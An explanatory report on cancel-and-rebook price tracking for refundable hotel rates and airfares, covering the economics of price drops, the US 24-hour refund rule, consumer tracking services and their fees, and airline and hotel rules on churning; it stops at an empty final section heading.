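# Cancel-and-rebook price tracking on refundable hotel rates and airfares

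## Refundable bookings, changing prices and rebooking

Cancel-and-rebook, or rebooking for short, means replacing a hotel or flight reservation with a cheaper one for the same stay or flight after the price falls. It is possible because hotels and airlines sell many bookings that customers can cancel without charge, and because they keep changing the prices of rooms and seats after the first customers have booked. Some travellers do it by hand, and others use software.

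*Cancel, rebook, save*, by Kmiecik and Antonio, defines the practice with a hotel example, adapted here. On 1 May a couple reserves a room for the night of 15 June at €140, breakfast included, with free cancellation. On 10 May the hotel offers the same room for the same night at €125. The couple books again at €125 and cancels the first reservation once the second is confirmed. They stay in the same hotel on the same night for €15 less (€45 less for three nights at those rates), and the hotel loses that amount in revenue. In the Portuguese hotel records that Kmiecik and Antonio studied, guests made the new reservation first in slightly more than half of the rebookings. The other guests cancelled first, with a small risk that someone else would take the cheaper room before they rebooked.

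With flights, the saving usually comes back as travel credit, which is less useful than money because it only buys later travel with the same airline. Suppose a passenger pays a US airline $500 for a main-cabin ticket, the standard economy fare one step above "basic economy". A month later, the airline sells the same flight in the same cabin for $400. The passenger can cancel and receive $500 in credit, then use $400 of it to rebook, leaving $100. The passenger has still spent $500 and gains only by flying with the airline again. Thrifty Traveler, a flight-deals site, describes a $1,000 booking to Japan that was rebooked for under $600, with the difference kept as Delta credit.

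### Why the price moves

A hotel can't sell a room for the night of 15 June once that night has passed, and an airline can't sell a seat once the plane has left. One more guest adds little to the hotel's costs, so a manager with rooms left over would rather sell them for €125 each than leave them empty. But the number of rooms is fixed, so the manager would rather not sell them all at €125 in April if some guests will pay €200 in June. Sellers try to manage both problems with dynamic pricing, which means changing the price of the same room or seat as demand and remaining capacity change.

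Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms and by 10 May has sold 40 of them for 15 June, when it would normally have sold 55. The manager expects 30 more bookings if the price stays at €140 and 40 more if it drops to €125. Keeping the price would bring in another €4,200, and cutting it would bring in €5,000. The cut is the better choice on those forecasts, but they don't account for the 40 guests who have already booked, some of whom might cancel and rebook at the lower price.

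Kmiecik and Antonio note that under revenue management theory (the study of how to price fixed capacity over time), hotel prices should rise as the date of the stay approaches, but low occupancy or a run of cancellations can push them down. Airlines work in much the same way. Tanner (2025) writes in *Airlines that offer you a credit if the price of airfare drops* that one passenger may pay $200 for an economy seat while the person in the next seat pays three times as much.

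A customer with a cancellable booking keeps the original price if prices rise and can move to the lower one if they fall. If a conference comes to town and the room goes to €190, the couple still pays €140. US airlines may not raise the price of a ticket after the customer has paid for it in full, apart from government taxes and fees that the customer agreed to in advance, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* page. In financial terms, a refundable reservation is an option, which gives the customer the right but not the obligation to buy the room at €140. Rebooking replaces it with an option to buy at €125. A guest who checked constantly and always rebooked when the price fell would pay the lowest refundable price offered between the day of booking and the last day for free cancellation.

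### What the customer can get back

Sellers also charge several prices for the same room at the same time, because customers differ in how much they will pay and how firm their plans are. The hotel above might sell its €140 room for €120 to anyone who pays immediately and gives up the right to cancel. A condition that limits who can buy at a lower price, such as this one or membership of a loyalty scheme, is called a rate fence. Here, it lets the hotel offer €120 to price-sensitive guests with firm plans without offering it to everyone. The hotel also gets its money early and a booking that is unlikely to be cancelled.

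The €140 price is a refundable rate, which means the guest can cancel before a stated deadline and pay nothing, or get the money back. This flexibility costs €20 a night more than the €120 prepaid rate. The cancellation deadline might be 6 p.m. on 13 June, two days before arrival. If the price falls to €100 on the morning of 14 June, the couple can't cancel and rebook at the lower price without paying the hotel's cancellation charge. A guest on the prepaid rate couldn't benefit from a price drop at any point, however large it was.

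Airline tickets have a middle category that hotels mostly lack. Passengers can often cancel a "non-refundable" US ticket and keep its value as travel credit, but they can't get the money back. Delta's *Cancel or Refund Your Flight* page describes the tiers. Extra fares and other refundable tickets return the full price to the original form of payment. Main Classic, the ordinary economy fare, is non-refundable, but on trips within the United States, and on those that start in the US or Canada, the passenger can cancel without a fee and receive an eCredit, Delta's name for travel credit. Basic fares carry a cancellation fee. The fee-free middle tier dates largely from 2020, when the big US airlines dropped most of their change fees.

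The value of the fall from $500 to $400 therefore depends on the ticket. On a refundable fare it is worth $100 in cash, though that passenger probably paid more than $500. On a Main Classic fare it is worth $100 in credit. On a Basic fare it is worth almost nothing, because Tanner put Delta's cancellation fee at $99 to $199 in 2025, and even the lowest fee would leave the passenger only $1 ahead. Tanner also reported that United's basic economy passengers could not cancel or change their tickets after the first day.

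The credit is also worth less than its face value, mainly because it expires. Delta's credit lasts one year from the purchase of the original ticket, so a passenger who bought in January and rebooked in October has about three months to use the remaining $100. For domestic trips, Delta's terms also require the passenger to complete the new journey within that year. Zach Griff, a travel writer quoted in Afar's *American Airlines Changes Its 24-Hour Refund Rule*, points out that some passengers never use their credits in time, which benefits the airline. A $100 credit is nearly as good as cash for a frequent flyer on one airline, but it may be worth nothing to someone who flies once every two years.

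### The US 24-hour rule

Under US rules, travelers who cancel within a day of purchase can get cash instead of that credit. Federal regulations require airlines to let customers either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours after booking, provided they book a week or more before departure (eCFR, *Customer Service Plan*, version current to 9 July 2026). Lonely Planet's *Can You Get a Refund on Your Flight?* (2026), published on 20 November, lists the same 24-hour and seven-day limits.

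The rule lets the airline choose whether to offer the hold or the refund. The week means exactly 168 hours, as the airline blog View from the Wing explains in *American Airlines Quietly Ends 24-Hour Refunds On Last-Minute Tickets* (2026), so a passenger who books a 9 a.m. flight on 12 June at noon on 5 June is three hours too late. The rule also covers only bookings made directly with the airline. Online travel agencies and other intermediaries may offer something similar, but the US Department of Transportation does not require them to.

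An airline that chooses the refund option must offer a full refund in the original form of payment. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013), the department's enforcement office considers failure to do so an unfair and deceptive practice. The airline may offer credit as an alternative, but may not preselect it or display it more prominently than the refund. American Airlines offers the 24-hour refund on every type of ticket it sells, according to its *Customer service FAQs* page.

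So if the $500 fare drops to $400 on the evening of purchase, and the flight is far enough off, the passenger can cancel, get $500 back on the card and rebook at $400, saving $100 in cash. If the drop comes two days later, the passenger gets the $100 as credit. Genter warns in *How to Rebook and Save When American Airlines Prices Drop* that even within 24 hours of purchase, a passenger who changes an American ticket gets only credit for the difference, while one who cancels and books again gets the full price back.

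The US Department of Transportation knows that customers use the window in this way, and plainly regards cancelling and buying again as normal. It advises that a refund and a new booking may cost less than a change fee plus any fare difference, though prices can move quickly. Under its 2013 guidance, when a customer calls within the 24 hours to change a trip that the rule covers, the airline should mention the rule and offer to cancel and rebook, unless it waives the change fee. Neither the advice nor the guidance is about seeking a lower fare on an unchanged flight.

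Airlines can be more generous than the rule. Delta, for example, has no seven-day condition for qualifying tickets bought directly from it, and according to its page, customers can cancel within the 24 hours "for any reason". American used to give the refund on tickets bought as little as two days before departure, but on 29 July 2026 it went back to the seven-day minimum. United, JetBlue and Southwest have the same minimum, according to CBS News' *American Airlines makes its flight refund policy more restrictive*.

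India has gone further than the United States. Since 26 March 2026, its aviation regulator has required airlines to let passengers cancel or amend a ticket without extra charges within 48 hours of buying it. For tickets bought on an airline's own website, this applies only if departure is at least 7 days away for a domestic flight or 15 for an international one. Hindustan Times' *No penalty for cancelling flight tickets within 48 hours of buying* (2026) lists a fare drop soon after purchase as one situation where the window helps.

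### What counts as rebooking

Rebooking in the strict sense means that a customer, or someone acting for the customer, cancels a live reservation and replaces it with another for the same stay or flight because the replacement is cheaper. The new booking can be made before or after the cancellation, and through the same sales channel or a different one. For example, a guest who cancels a reservation on a booking site and takes the same room for less on the hotel's own site has rebooked. The traveller may not receive the saving. Kmiecik and Antonio describe travel agents who replace a booking with a cheaper one and keep the margin.

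A fare adjustment gets a similar result without a cancellation, because the airline reprices the existing ticket to the lower fare. Tanner reports that passengers on eligible American and Delta fares can phone to ask for this, and that on an ordinary non-refundable ticket they receive the difference as credit. On the $500 ticket, the passenger again ends up with $100 of credit, but never gives up the seat and so doesn't risk losing it. American's website will not reprice the same flight in the same cabin, so Genter describes a workaround in which the passenger changes to a different flight, confirms, and then changes back. The passenger ends up on the original flight with a credit, but this is closer to rebooking because they briefly hold a ticket for another flight instead.

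Under a price-match guarantee, the original booking also stands, and the company that gave the guarantee refunds some or all of the difference. According to Tanner, Alaska Airlines refunds the difference if a customer finds the same flight elsewhere for at least $10 less within 24 hours of buying. Intermediaries also offer guarantees. Capital One's travel site monitors the fare for ten days on bookings that its algorithm recommended making immediately, and refunds up to $50 of any drop, according to *Stop searching* (Craft, 2026). If the fare fell from $500 to $400, the customer would get back half the difference. The company decides whether to offer a guarantee and sets its cap and time limit, whereas a customer who rebooks needs only the right to cancel and a lower publicly available price.

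A hotel can lose more when guests cancel to stay elsewhere than when they rebook with it at a lower price. If the couple cancels its €140 room because a rival across the street charges €125, the first hotel loses the whole €140 unless it can resell the room. If the couple instead rebooks at the first hotel for €125, that hotel loses €15. Kmiecik and Antonio count only replacements at the same property, with the same arrival date and number of guests, and call the difference between the two booking values revenue displacement. A hotel that wants to discourage rebooking therefore has to consider that some of these guests would have gone to the rival if they could not get the €125 price from it.

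Travellers who rebook, and the services that do it for them, see rebooking as an ordinary use of a right to cancel that the seller offered and the customer paid for. Sellers who object say the price of that right never accounted for rebooking, and that if enough customers do it, free cancellation will become more expensive or harder to find for everyone.

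## How price-tracking services capture a price drop

Rebooking by hand means checking the same room or flight for weeks and acting before a lower price disappears. Price-tracking services take over some or all of that work. Their software reads the original booking, finds the same room or fare, keeps checking its price and determines whether a drop is worth taking. Someone then has to make the new booking, confirm it and cancel the old one before its cancellation deadline. A mistake at any of these steps can cost more than the rebooking would save.

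### Reading the booking and finding a match

Most services start from the confirmation email, which the traveller forwards or the service finds by scanning the traveller's inbox. JetBack, an app that tracks tickets on US airlines, accepts only the airline's original email. According to JetBack's *Frequently Asked Questions*, screenshots, PDFs and other sellers' receipts don't reliably contain the fare type, price and ticket rules. An error in these details carries into every later step. For example, if the software misses that the couple's €140 room includes breakfast, it will treat the same room without breakfast at €125 as a saving, though buying two breakfasts at €10 each would leave the couple €5 worse off.

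A service can also miss savings if it starts tracking a booking late. NerdWallet's *This Service Gets You Flight Credits When Prices Drop* reports that hotel bookings forwarded to Gondola, a hotel-booking platform that also tracks reservations made elsewhere, can take up to 24 hours to show up. A 24-hour delay on an airline ticket would use up the whole period in which a US passenger can cancel for cash. JetBack says most flights appear in its app within minutes.

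Flights are easier to match than hotel rooms, because the flight number, date, cabin and fare class describe almost everything the passenger bought. *TRIPBAM* (Piccoli and Pigni, 2016), a case study of a hotel price tracker from Dallas, reproduces one of the company's alerts. The alert offered a room in Fort Worth for $139 a night, with a $320.85 penalty for cancelling after noon on the day before arrival, and listed the amenities as "Unknown". A guest whose original rate included breakfast couldn't tell from the alert whether the new rate did.

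The other common trap is a cheaper rate with worse cancellation terms. Software that compared only prices would move the couple from their €140 refundable rate to the hotel's €120 prepaid rate, and they would lose the right to cancel without choosing to. According to Gondola's *AutoSave*, the company rebooks a hotel automatically only if the room, rate and cancellation policy match exactly. Otherwise it emails the traveller to ask. TRIPBAM was willing to offer rates with cancellation penalties when arrival was close, which is reasonable because the right to cancel is worth little to someone travelling tomorrow.

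Strict matching finds fewer savings. TRIPBAM estimated that it would find a saving 15% of the time if it could offer any room type at the same hotel, against 5% for the identical type. A service that advertises frequent savings may simply be matching more loosely than its rivals.

Rebooking at a lower price can also mean losing loyalty benefits. Hotel chains often give no points or credit towards elite status for rooms booked through other companies' sites. Gondola's *Pruvo alternative* argues that the lost benefits are often worth more than a $40 saving. Gondola sells direct bookings, so it has an interest in saying this, but it could well be true for a guest who is one night short of a higher status. Air travellers risk losing upgrades and paid extras, which an airline may need to cancel before it can reprice a ticket, according to JetBack. The View from the Wing blogger, who began using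 a tracker called pAiback in August 2026, planned to switch off tracking for any flight once an upgrade came through.

### Checking the price and deciding when to act

Brown University's travel agency tracks prices on staff trips and checks hotel bookings once a day, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Those checks miss a price drop that starts at noon and ends by evening. SmarterTravel's *Travel Technology* reported that Yapta, an early airfare tracker, was already checking fares several times a day in 2007.

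More frequent checks would catch more drops, but each check queries a booking system whose operator earns its money from bookings. Piccoli and Pigni report that Expedia gave its partners free access as long as they made no more than 500 queries per booking. A service that checks ten reservations once a day for 60 days makes 600 queries. If only one of the ten leads to a new booking, the service exceeds that limit, and hourly checks would put it far over.

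Services also need a rule for which drops to ignore. Craft reports that Autopilot, another airfare service, acts when a fare falls by $20 or more. Brown's agency requires a net saving of at least $50 on a flight or $15 on a hotel stay. One reason for a threshold is that some "refundable" bookings cost money to refund. Money Talks News' *The Hidden Catch behind Some ‘Refundable’ Travel Bookings* describes a distribution charge of about $30 that some airlines keep even on refundable tickets, and a small hotel in Washington state that charges about 5% on every cancellation. On a three-night booking at €140 a night, a 5% charge would be €21, almost half of the €45 the couple would save by rebooking.

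There is usually little reason to hold out for a bigger drop. If the replacement has the same cancellation terms, the couple can move from €140 to €125 and later from €125 to €110. Brown says an eligible hotel booking gets rebooked 1.2 times on average. Its flight program, however, stops tracking after the first successful repricing, so a $50 saving in the morning rules out a $150 saving that afternoon.

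### Booking first or cancelling first

For hotels, booking the new rate before cancelling the old one is nearly always better. The guest briefly holds two reservations, which costs nothing if the hotel collects payment at checkout. If both bookings are prepaid, the guest has to cover both until the refund arrives. For the couple's three nights, that means €420 on one card and €375 on the same card or another. *How Hotel Repricings Work*, by the tracker axel, describes booking the new rate and then refunding the old booking. axel asks for the traveller's approval before the first rebooking.

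The main danger in booking the replacement first is forgetting to cancel the original. A guest who forgets pays for both rooms, a total of €265 for a one-night stay that would have cost €140. If each rebooking saves €15, forgetting once in about nine rebookings wipes out the savings. The guest should also check the replacement's cancellation deadline. Money Talks News reports that William Farrer, a retired attorney, paid $3,228 for a New Orleans hotel booking that was "refundable for a limited period". Seconds later, he received an email saying that the period had already expired.

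Cancelling first avoids the double booking but leaves the guest with no room until the new booking goes through, and the price can rise in the meantime. The Post Newspaper's *Priceline canceled my reservation and left me with a $360 bill* (2026) describes a case, unrelated to price tracking, in which a Priceline agent cancelled a customer's two hotel rooms by mistake. The customer had paid $502, and the same rooms on the same dates now cost $862. Priceline refunded the difference only after a consumer advocate stepped in.

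The couple would save €15 by rebooking at €125. If they cancelled first and the cheaper room disappeared, they would pay €190, which is €50 more than their original booking. Cancelling first would lose money on average only if the chance of this were above about 23%, and over a gap of a few minutes it is surely much lower. But booking the new room before cancelling the old one saves the same €15 without the risk.

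Whether the guest cancels or rebooks first, the hotel is the best place to confirm the result, because a booking site's records can be wrong. View from the Wing's *Booked A Non-Refundable Hotel By Mistake* describes a traveller who had asked the Bilt rewards site to cancel a hotel room. The hotel cancelled it and refunded the money, but Bilt's app still showed the reservation as active months later. The traveller lost nothing, but if the site had instead shown a cancellation that never reached the hotel, the hotel could have charged the traveller for not turning up.

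Flights are different because the credit from the old ticket usually pays for the new one. A passenger who buys the $400 ticket before cancelling the $500 one has to spend another $400 and is left with $500 of credit to use before it expires. Points Path's *How to rebook your flight for free when the price drops* therefore tells American Airlines customers to cancel first and then rebook with the credit, which lasts a year for members of the airline's loyalty program and six months for everyone else. The passenger has no seat between cancelling and rebooking, so it makes sense to check immediately before cancelling that the lower fare is still on sale.

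Brown's agency avoids the credit problem by replacing the ticket within the void window, a short period after purchase when an agency can cancel a ticket before the airline settles the payment. The original charge then disappears or is refunded to the card. The university asks staff to wait 24 hours before buying seat upgrades, because an upgrade can lock the ticket and prevent the swap.

### Alerts, rebooking and fare adjustments

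Some services only send an alert. Google does this for flights and for individual hotels, as Hospitality Today's *Google price tracking reshapes the hotel booking journey* (2026) describes. Alerts are often free, and they leave the traveller in control of the terms. But the traveller has to act while the lower price is still available and the old booking can still be cancelled. Gondola claims that a "meaningful share" of alerts expire unused, but gives no figure. Piccoli and Pigni report that even TRIPBAM's corporate clients took up only about half of the cheaper bookings it found for them.

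Services that rebook make the new reservation and cancel the old one for the traveller. Gondola does this for many refundable hotel rates once the traveller puts a card on file, and StaySaavy, a newer company, offers something similar. The traveller no longer has to act quickly, but depends entirely on the software to match the room correctly and cancel the right booking.

JetBack, Junova and pAiback instead ask the airline for a fare adjustment on the existing ticket, so the passenger can't end up with two tickets or none. In The Points Guy's *The tool that found me multiple surprise flight credits worth $173* (2026), a writer using Junova received several credits from United in one week and kept the same seats. NerdWallet describes Gondola's flight product as rebooking, but Gondola says passengers keep their reservation and confirmation number, which makes it a fare adjustment too.

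Fare adjustments also have limits. JetBack can't claim a drop on the return half of a round trip once the outbound flight has left, and it suggests buying two one-way tickets instead. Signing up with several services doesn't increase the credit. A writer for The Points Guy had pAiback and Junova track the same flights and found that only the first service to catch a drop gets the credit.

A larger problem is that the airline has to cooperate. In early October 2026, Alaska Airlines stopped honouring fare drops through customer service and told passengers to cancel their tickets and rebook at the lower fare instead, according to The Straits Times' *As US airlines deploy AI pricing tools, start-ups help travellers cash in*. Gondola and pAiback had both listed Alaska as a supported airline that summer.

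### From Yapta to pAiback

Yapta launched in 2007 as a free airfare tracker for consumers. Users installed a browser add-on and tagged the flights they wanted to follow. Change fees often wiped out the saving because, as View from the Wing recalls, fares didn't usually fall by more than $150. Yapta says in Business Travel News Europe's *Meet the Disruptors Yapta* that it turned to corporate customers in 2012 with an airfare product and added hotels in 2014. Coupa, which makes software for managing company spending, bought Yapta in 2020.

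Yapta's history is also a reason to be cautious about the savings these companies advertise. Its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times around the start of 2017 that Yapta had saved fliers $750 million since 2007. When Coupa bought the company three years later, the press release put total savings at more than $350 million, GeekWire reported. The first figure may have included price drops that Yapta found but nobody claimed.

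Hotel price drops were easier to capture because guests could already cancel refundable bookings without a fee. In 2012, TripAdvisor launched Tingo, a booking site that rebooked its own customers whenever their room got cheaper. It refunded the difference to their card a few days after checkout, according to PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor launches money back hotel booking site Tingo*. Customers could set a minimum price drop, such as $10. Tingo controlled both the old booking and the new one, which removed much of the risk of a failed switch, but it could only help people who had booked through its site.

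TRIPBAM, founded in 2012, tracked hotel bookings wherever the traveller had made them. It could also search a "cluster" of similar hotels nearby, though this report doesn't count moving to a different hotel as rebooking. Two months after its launch, large companies began asking to use it for all their bookings. Consumers were a less attractive market because many used TRIPBAM to find a price and then booked elsewhere, so it earned no commission. By 2016, corporate trips made up more than 90% of the reservations it monitored. Emburse, which makes expense software, later bought TRIPBAM and now sells its price tracking to companies as Emburse Reshop.

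Service, a startup that claimed compensation for delayed flights, added hotel rebooking in 2018. According to Quartz's *A new app promises to save early birds from overpaying*, Service scanned users' inboxes for hotel reservations and rebooked those that weren't prepaid. Gondola's *Automatic hotel rebooking*, a market survey updated in August 2026, mentions neither Service nor Tingo. It lists Pruvo, which had left the consumer market a few months earlier, as the only other consumer service that had rebooked hotels automatically.

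Gondola's description of Pruvo is doubtful. The Manual wrote that Pruvo, founded in 2016, emailed travellers a link to a rebooking tool and never changed their reservations itself. Point Me to the Plane also describes instructions for booking the cheaper room and then cancelling the more expensive one. These accounts are more believable than Gondola's because Gondola is a competitor trying to win over Pruvo's former users by presenting itself as the closest replacement.

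Current consumer flight services depend on US airlines having ended most change fees in 2020. JetBack launched in 2025, and Gondola added flights to its hotel tracking on 29 April 2026. JetBack, Junova, Refare, pAiback, Autopilot and Gondola were serving consumers in 2026. Yapta's and TRIPBAM's technology is now part of corporate software, and Pruvo sells only to other travel businesses.

### What the services charge

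JetBack charges $100 a year, however much it saves. Junova and pAiback take 20% of each saving, and Refare takes 25%. Autopilot also takes 25%, or 15% from customers who pay $99 a year for its Pro plan. JetBack's fee equals a 20% commission when the year's savings reach $500, and a 25% commission when they reach $400.

| Savings in a year | Junova or pAiback (20%) | Refare or Autopilot (25%) | JetBack ($100) | Autopilot Pro ($99 plus 15%) |
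|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $25 | $100 | $114 |
| $400 | $80 | $100 | $100 | $159 |
| $500 | $100 | $125 | $100 | $174 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $250 | $100 | $249 |

Autopilot's Pro plan is cheaper than its ordinary plan only above $990 of savings a year, though it also covers flights bought with miles.

Whether a traveller reaches $500 depends mostly on the size of the drops. At launch, JetBack (2025) said early users were getting average credits of $220 per flight. At that average, three credits would be enough. A writer for The Points Guy who tried two services side by side got one credit of nearly $25 and another of $17. A traveller getting $25 each time would need 20 credits in a year to justify the subscription. Most people don't fly nearly that often, so a commission is the safer choice for them.

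JetBack also promised at launch that members would pay only if it saved them more than the membership cost. Its FAQ now gives the annual price without that condition. If the promise still holds, a member who saves $80 pays nothing, and the worst result is saving just over $100 and keeping almost none of it.

These comparisons treat a dollar of credit as a dollar of cash, which overstates what customers gain from any service that charges a fee. On a $100 credit, pAiback charges the customer's card $20. A frequent flyer who spends the whole credit on flights they would have bought anyway gains $80. Someone who uses only half of it before it expires gains $30, and someone who never uses it loses $20.

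Gondola charges no fee and says travellers keep all the saving. It presumably earns commission from hotels on the bookings it makes. Expedia sells price-drop protection in advance and, if the fare falls, pays the difference without rebooking. Craft found it priced at $17 on a $249 ticket, so the fare would have to drop about 7% before the customer came out ahead.

### Who keeps the saving

A traveller who rebooks by hand keeps the whole saving, and one who uses a commission service keeps 75% to 80%. On business trips the saving normally goes to the employer, which paid for the booking. Brown gives an example of a $200 reservation that falls to $120. The university and its agency, World Travel, split the $80 equally, so Brown pays $120 for the booking and a $40 fee, or $160 in total. The agency takes a much larger share than any of the consumer services, but Brown pays no subscription and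 its staff don't have to do anything. The employee keeps the loyalty points but gets none of the money.

Services that earn booking commissions can earn more from a rebooking than the traveller saves. According to Piccoli and Pigni, bookings through intermediaries cost hotels 15% to 35%. Suppose the couple first booked directly with the hotel at €140 and then rebooked at €125 through a service that earns 15%. The couple saves €15, the service earns €18.75, and the hotel receives €106.25 instead of €140.

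The same commissions give an established booking site a reason not to offer rebooking. If the couple had first booked through a site that earns 15%, moving them to the lower price would cut its commission from €21 to €18.75. TRIPBAM's founder, Steve Reynolds, expected the big booking sites to stay out of his market for this reason.

An agency can also keep the whole saving if it sells rooms at its own price. Suppose it buys a room from a supplier for €120 and sells it to a traveller for €140. If the supplier's price falls to €105, the agency can cancel its booking, rebook the same room and raise its margin from €20 to €35. The traveller still pays €140 and may never know about the rebooking.

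Pruvo now sells software that lets a travel seller capture a lower rate without asking the traveller to do anything, according to AltexSoft's *Web Travel Pays $17.4M for Pruvo as Hotel AI Gets Practical*. The seller could pass the saving on to the traveller, but PhocusWire describes the product as a way for travel companies to improve their margins. Web Travel Group, whose WebBeds business supplies hotel rooms to agencies and tour operators, agreed in 2026 to buy Pruvo for about A$26.7 million (US$17.4 million).

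## What sellers' terms allow and forbid

The contract for a refundable room allows a guest to cancel before the deadline and book the room again for less. The usual conditions set a deadline and a charge for missing it, but don't limit the guest's reasons for cancelling. Airlines, however, forbid travel agencies to repeatedly book and cancel the same flight, and Delta says it will charge agencies when software does this to get a lower fare. A price-tracking service may also break the rules of a seller's website, even if its customers are entitled to rebook.

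### What guests and passengers may do

Marriott (2026) states in its terms of use that cancellation policies vary by hotel and type of reservation, and that the policy for a booking appears when the guest books. The right to cancel therefore depends on the rate the guest chooses. In *Confused by rate rules*, a thread on the travel forum FlyerTalk, Eujeanie (2024) copied the conditions of one Marriott rate, under which the guest could cancel without charge until 11:59 p.m. hotel time three days before arrival and would owe $233.33 after that. The cancellation clause didn't require a reason.

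The description of the same rate also included "Full prepayment required. Non-refundable." If those terms apply, the guest gains nothing from a price drop. Anyone who plans to rebook should get the hotel to confirm the cancellation terms before paying.

Park Hotel Group promotes its flexible rate in *Offer Details* by telling guests that their plans may change, and it lets them cancel free of charge up to two days before arrival. It doesn't make a change of plans a condition, so guests may cancel even if their plans haven't changed. Someone who objects to rebooking could still argue that these guests are using the offer for something else, and the terms don't settle whether that is fair to the hotel.

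Hotel chains do keep some wider powers. Marriott bans false bookings and may cancel a transaction if a user appears to have engaged in "fraudulent or inappropriate activity". Hilton's *Intermediary Agreement*, its contract with companies that sell its rooms, has a similar clause that also covers attempts to get around the hotel's policies. A hotel would struggle to use either clause against the couple who swap a €140 room for a €125 one, because they cancel before the deadline, as the policy allows, and intend to use the replacement. It would have a better case against a program that made and cancelled dozens of reservations for one guest.

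Whether airline passengers can cancel depends on the type of ticket. If a ticket can be cancelled, a lower price seems to be an acceptable reason. Delta lets passengers cancel for any reason in the first 24 hours, and Alaska now tells its passengers to cancel and rebook when a fare drops.

Passengers should still check the airline's contract, because it may override a confirmation email. Under United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025), the contract overrides any conflicting terms on the ticket or receipt. United also banned AI agents in 2026, so a passenger's right to cancel may not extend to software acting for them.

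### What travel agencies may do

Many travel agencies book flights through global distribution systems (GDSs), computer networks such as Amadeus and Sabre that show flights from many airlines. Airlines have separate rules for GDS users. Delta's *Notice of Booking Policy Enforcement* covers every GDS user in the United States, including agencies that Delta has not appointed to sell its tickets. An agency accepts the rules by making a Delta booking. If a smaller agency breaks them while working through a larger one, Delta may hold the larger one responsible. A company's travel agency that rebooks a flight through Sabre is a GDS user, unlike a passenger who rebooks on Delta's website.

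The most important rules for rebooking concern churning, the airlines' term for repeatedly booking and cancelling the same itinerary. American Airlines' *Debit Memos*, a page last updated in June 2025, defines it as "excessive or constant book/cancel activity". American prohibits agents from churning to avoid ticketing deadlines or inventory controls, to block seats, or to meet the booking targets that GDSs set for agencies, but it does not list finding a lower fare among the prohibited purposes.

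American doesn't say how many cancellations are excessive or how much it charges for churning. It bills agencies through debit memos, which are invoices for breaking its booking or ticketing rules. An agency that rebooks a passenger once to save $100 is probably safe, but one whose software rebooks the same passenger after every $20 fare drop is taking more of a risk.

Delta is stricter. Its definition covers repeated booking or cancelling of the same itinerary "in the same class or different classes of service". This wording matters because airlines divide a single cabin into several booking classes with different prices, and a fare drop often means a cheaper class has become available again. Delta lists much the same purposes as American, but adds that the list is not complete. Delta's *Inventory and Booking Violations*, a tip sheet for agencies, rules out churning for any reason, including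 "to find a fare", and tells agents to check fares without completing a booking.

Delta's *Booking Violations*, a list of questions and answers for agencies, covers software that keeps looking for lower fares, then cancels and rebooks when it finds one. Delta says that it knows about these programs, that they raise its costs, and that it "will assess fees in such instances". It doesn't name the fee, but it most likely means the one for churning.

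That fee is $3.50 per segment (one flight in an itinerary). Delta currently charges $10 per segment for duplicate bookings and $15 for speculative or fictitious ones, the same fees as in its January 2016 notice. Delta also adds $50 for each debit memo it issues.

Suppose an agency keeps half of what it saves by rebooking, as Brown University's agency does. If it rebooks a $500 nonstop round trip on Delta for $400, it earns $50. If Delta charges for both segments, the agency owes $7 for churning and $50 for the memo, so it loses $7. If Delta instead put 20 such trips on one memo, the fees would fall to $9.50 a trip and the agency would keep $40.50. The fees alone would then do little to stop an agency that rebooks in bulk. But Delta can also restrict an agency's bookings or end its appointment, and few agencies would risk that for $40.50 a trip.

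When Delta checks for churning, it ignores anything an agency does on the same date as the original booking. This window can be much shorter than the 24 hours in which a passenger who booked directly can usually cancel for a full refund. An agency that books at 11 p.m. has one hour before its changes start to count. If it swaps the ticket at 9 a.m. the next day, Delta could treat the swap as churning, though a direct customer could usually still get a full refund then.

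Virgin Atlantic counts an agency's rebooking as churning from the third booking, which is the fifth transaction in the sequence book, cancel, book, cancel, book. An agency can rebook once without reaching the limit, but a second rebooking reaches it. Brown's flight program, which stops after one successful repricing, would stay below the limit. Unlike Delta, Virgin Atlantic includes activity on the day of the original booking. It also holds agencies responsible for churning by their software.

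Virgin Atlantic's definition refers only to rebooking in the same class, so a swap into a cheaper booking class might not count. An agency would be unwise to rely on this, because the airline's examples also include repeated booking and cancelling "with little to no change to the itinerary".

Air India is more lenient. Its *Agency Debit Memo (ADM) Policy*, in force since October 2023, lets an agency churn an economy booking four times and a premium one ten times without charge. Each further churn costs $10 per passenger per segment, plus a 10.5% administration fee. Few travellers would see enough price drops on one trip to reach these limits.

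### What a cancelled booking costs an airline

Delta objects to rebooking software because it raises the airline's costs, mostly through GDS fees. The GDSs charge Delta for almost all booking activity, including sales, cancellations and waitlisting. An ordinary sale of a nonstop round trip involves two chargeable transactions, one for each flight. If the agency cancels and rebooks, two cancellations and two new sales bring the total to six. A second rebooking brings it to ten, all for one passenger who is now paying Delta less.

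Delta doesn't publish what it pays for each transaction, so it is hard to tell whether $3.50 covers the cost or is meant as a deterrent. Air India also says it pays for bookings and cancellations, and describes its charges to agencies as a way to recover excessive GDS costs.

When a passenger rebooks on Delta's own website, Delta loses the same $100 in fare but pays no GDS fees for the extra transactions. This helps explain why Delta lets passengers rebook but charges agencies for doing so.

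Airlines can also lose the sale of a seat. Delta says it takes a direct loss on any segment that an agency books but neither cancels nor uses, because it pays the GDS fees and can't sell the seat to anyone else. A completed rebooking mostly avoids the lost sale, because the passenger ends up with one seat and uses it. Virgin Atlantic also applies its churning rule to bookings made through New Distribution Capability, a newer standard for sending airline offers to agencies, often without a traditional GDS. GDS fees are therefore probably not its only concern.

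Delta's *Agent Code of Conduct for Rest of World* (2025), which applies outside North America and Europe, requires agents to make commercially reasonable efforts to reduce the airline's GDS and credit card costs. Rebooking can increase both, partly because the refund and new purchase add card transactions. The code also lets agents refund a ticket only when the customer or Delta expressly demands it, unless the law requires otherwise. A traveller who tells an agency to "rebook whenever the price falls" has arguably made that demand in advance, but Delta doesn't say whether a standing instruction is enough.

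Hotels can have less reason to worry about how often guests cancel and rebook. When a guest pays the hotel directly, Hilton's agreement bases the intermediary's commission on completed stays. If the guest cancels a €140 reservation and rebooks through the same intermediary at €125, the hotel owes commission only on the €125 once the stay is completed. The agreement's cancellation clause sets no charge for repeated bookings, as long as the hotel receives the cancellation by its deadline.

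### Telling rebooking from duplicate and speculative bookings

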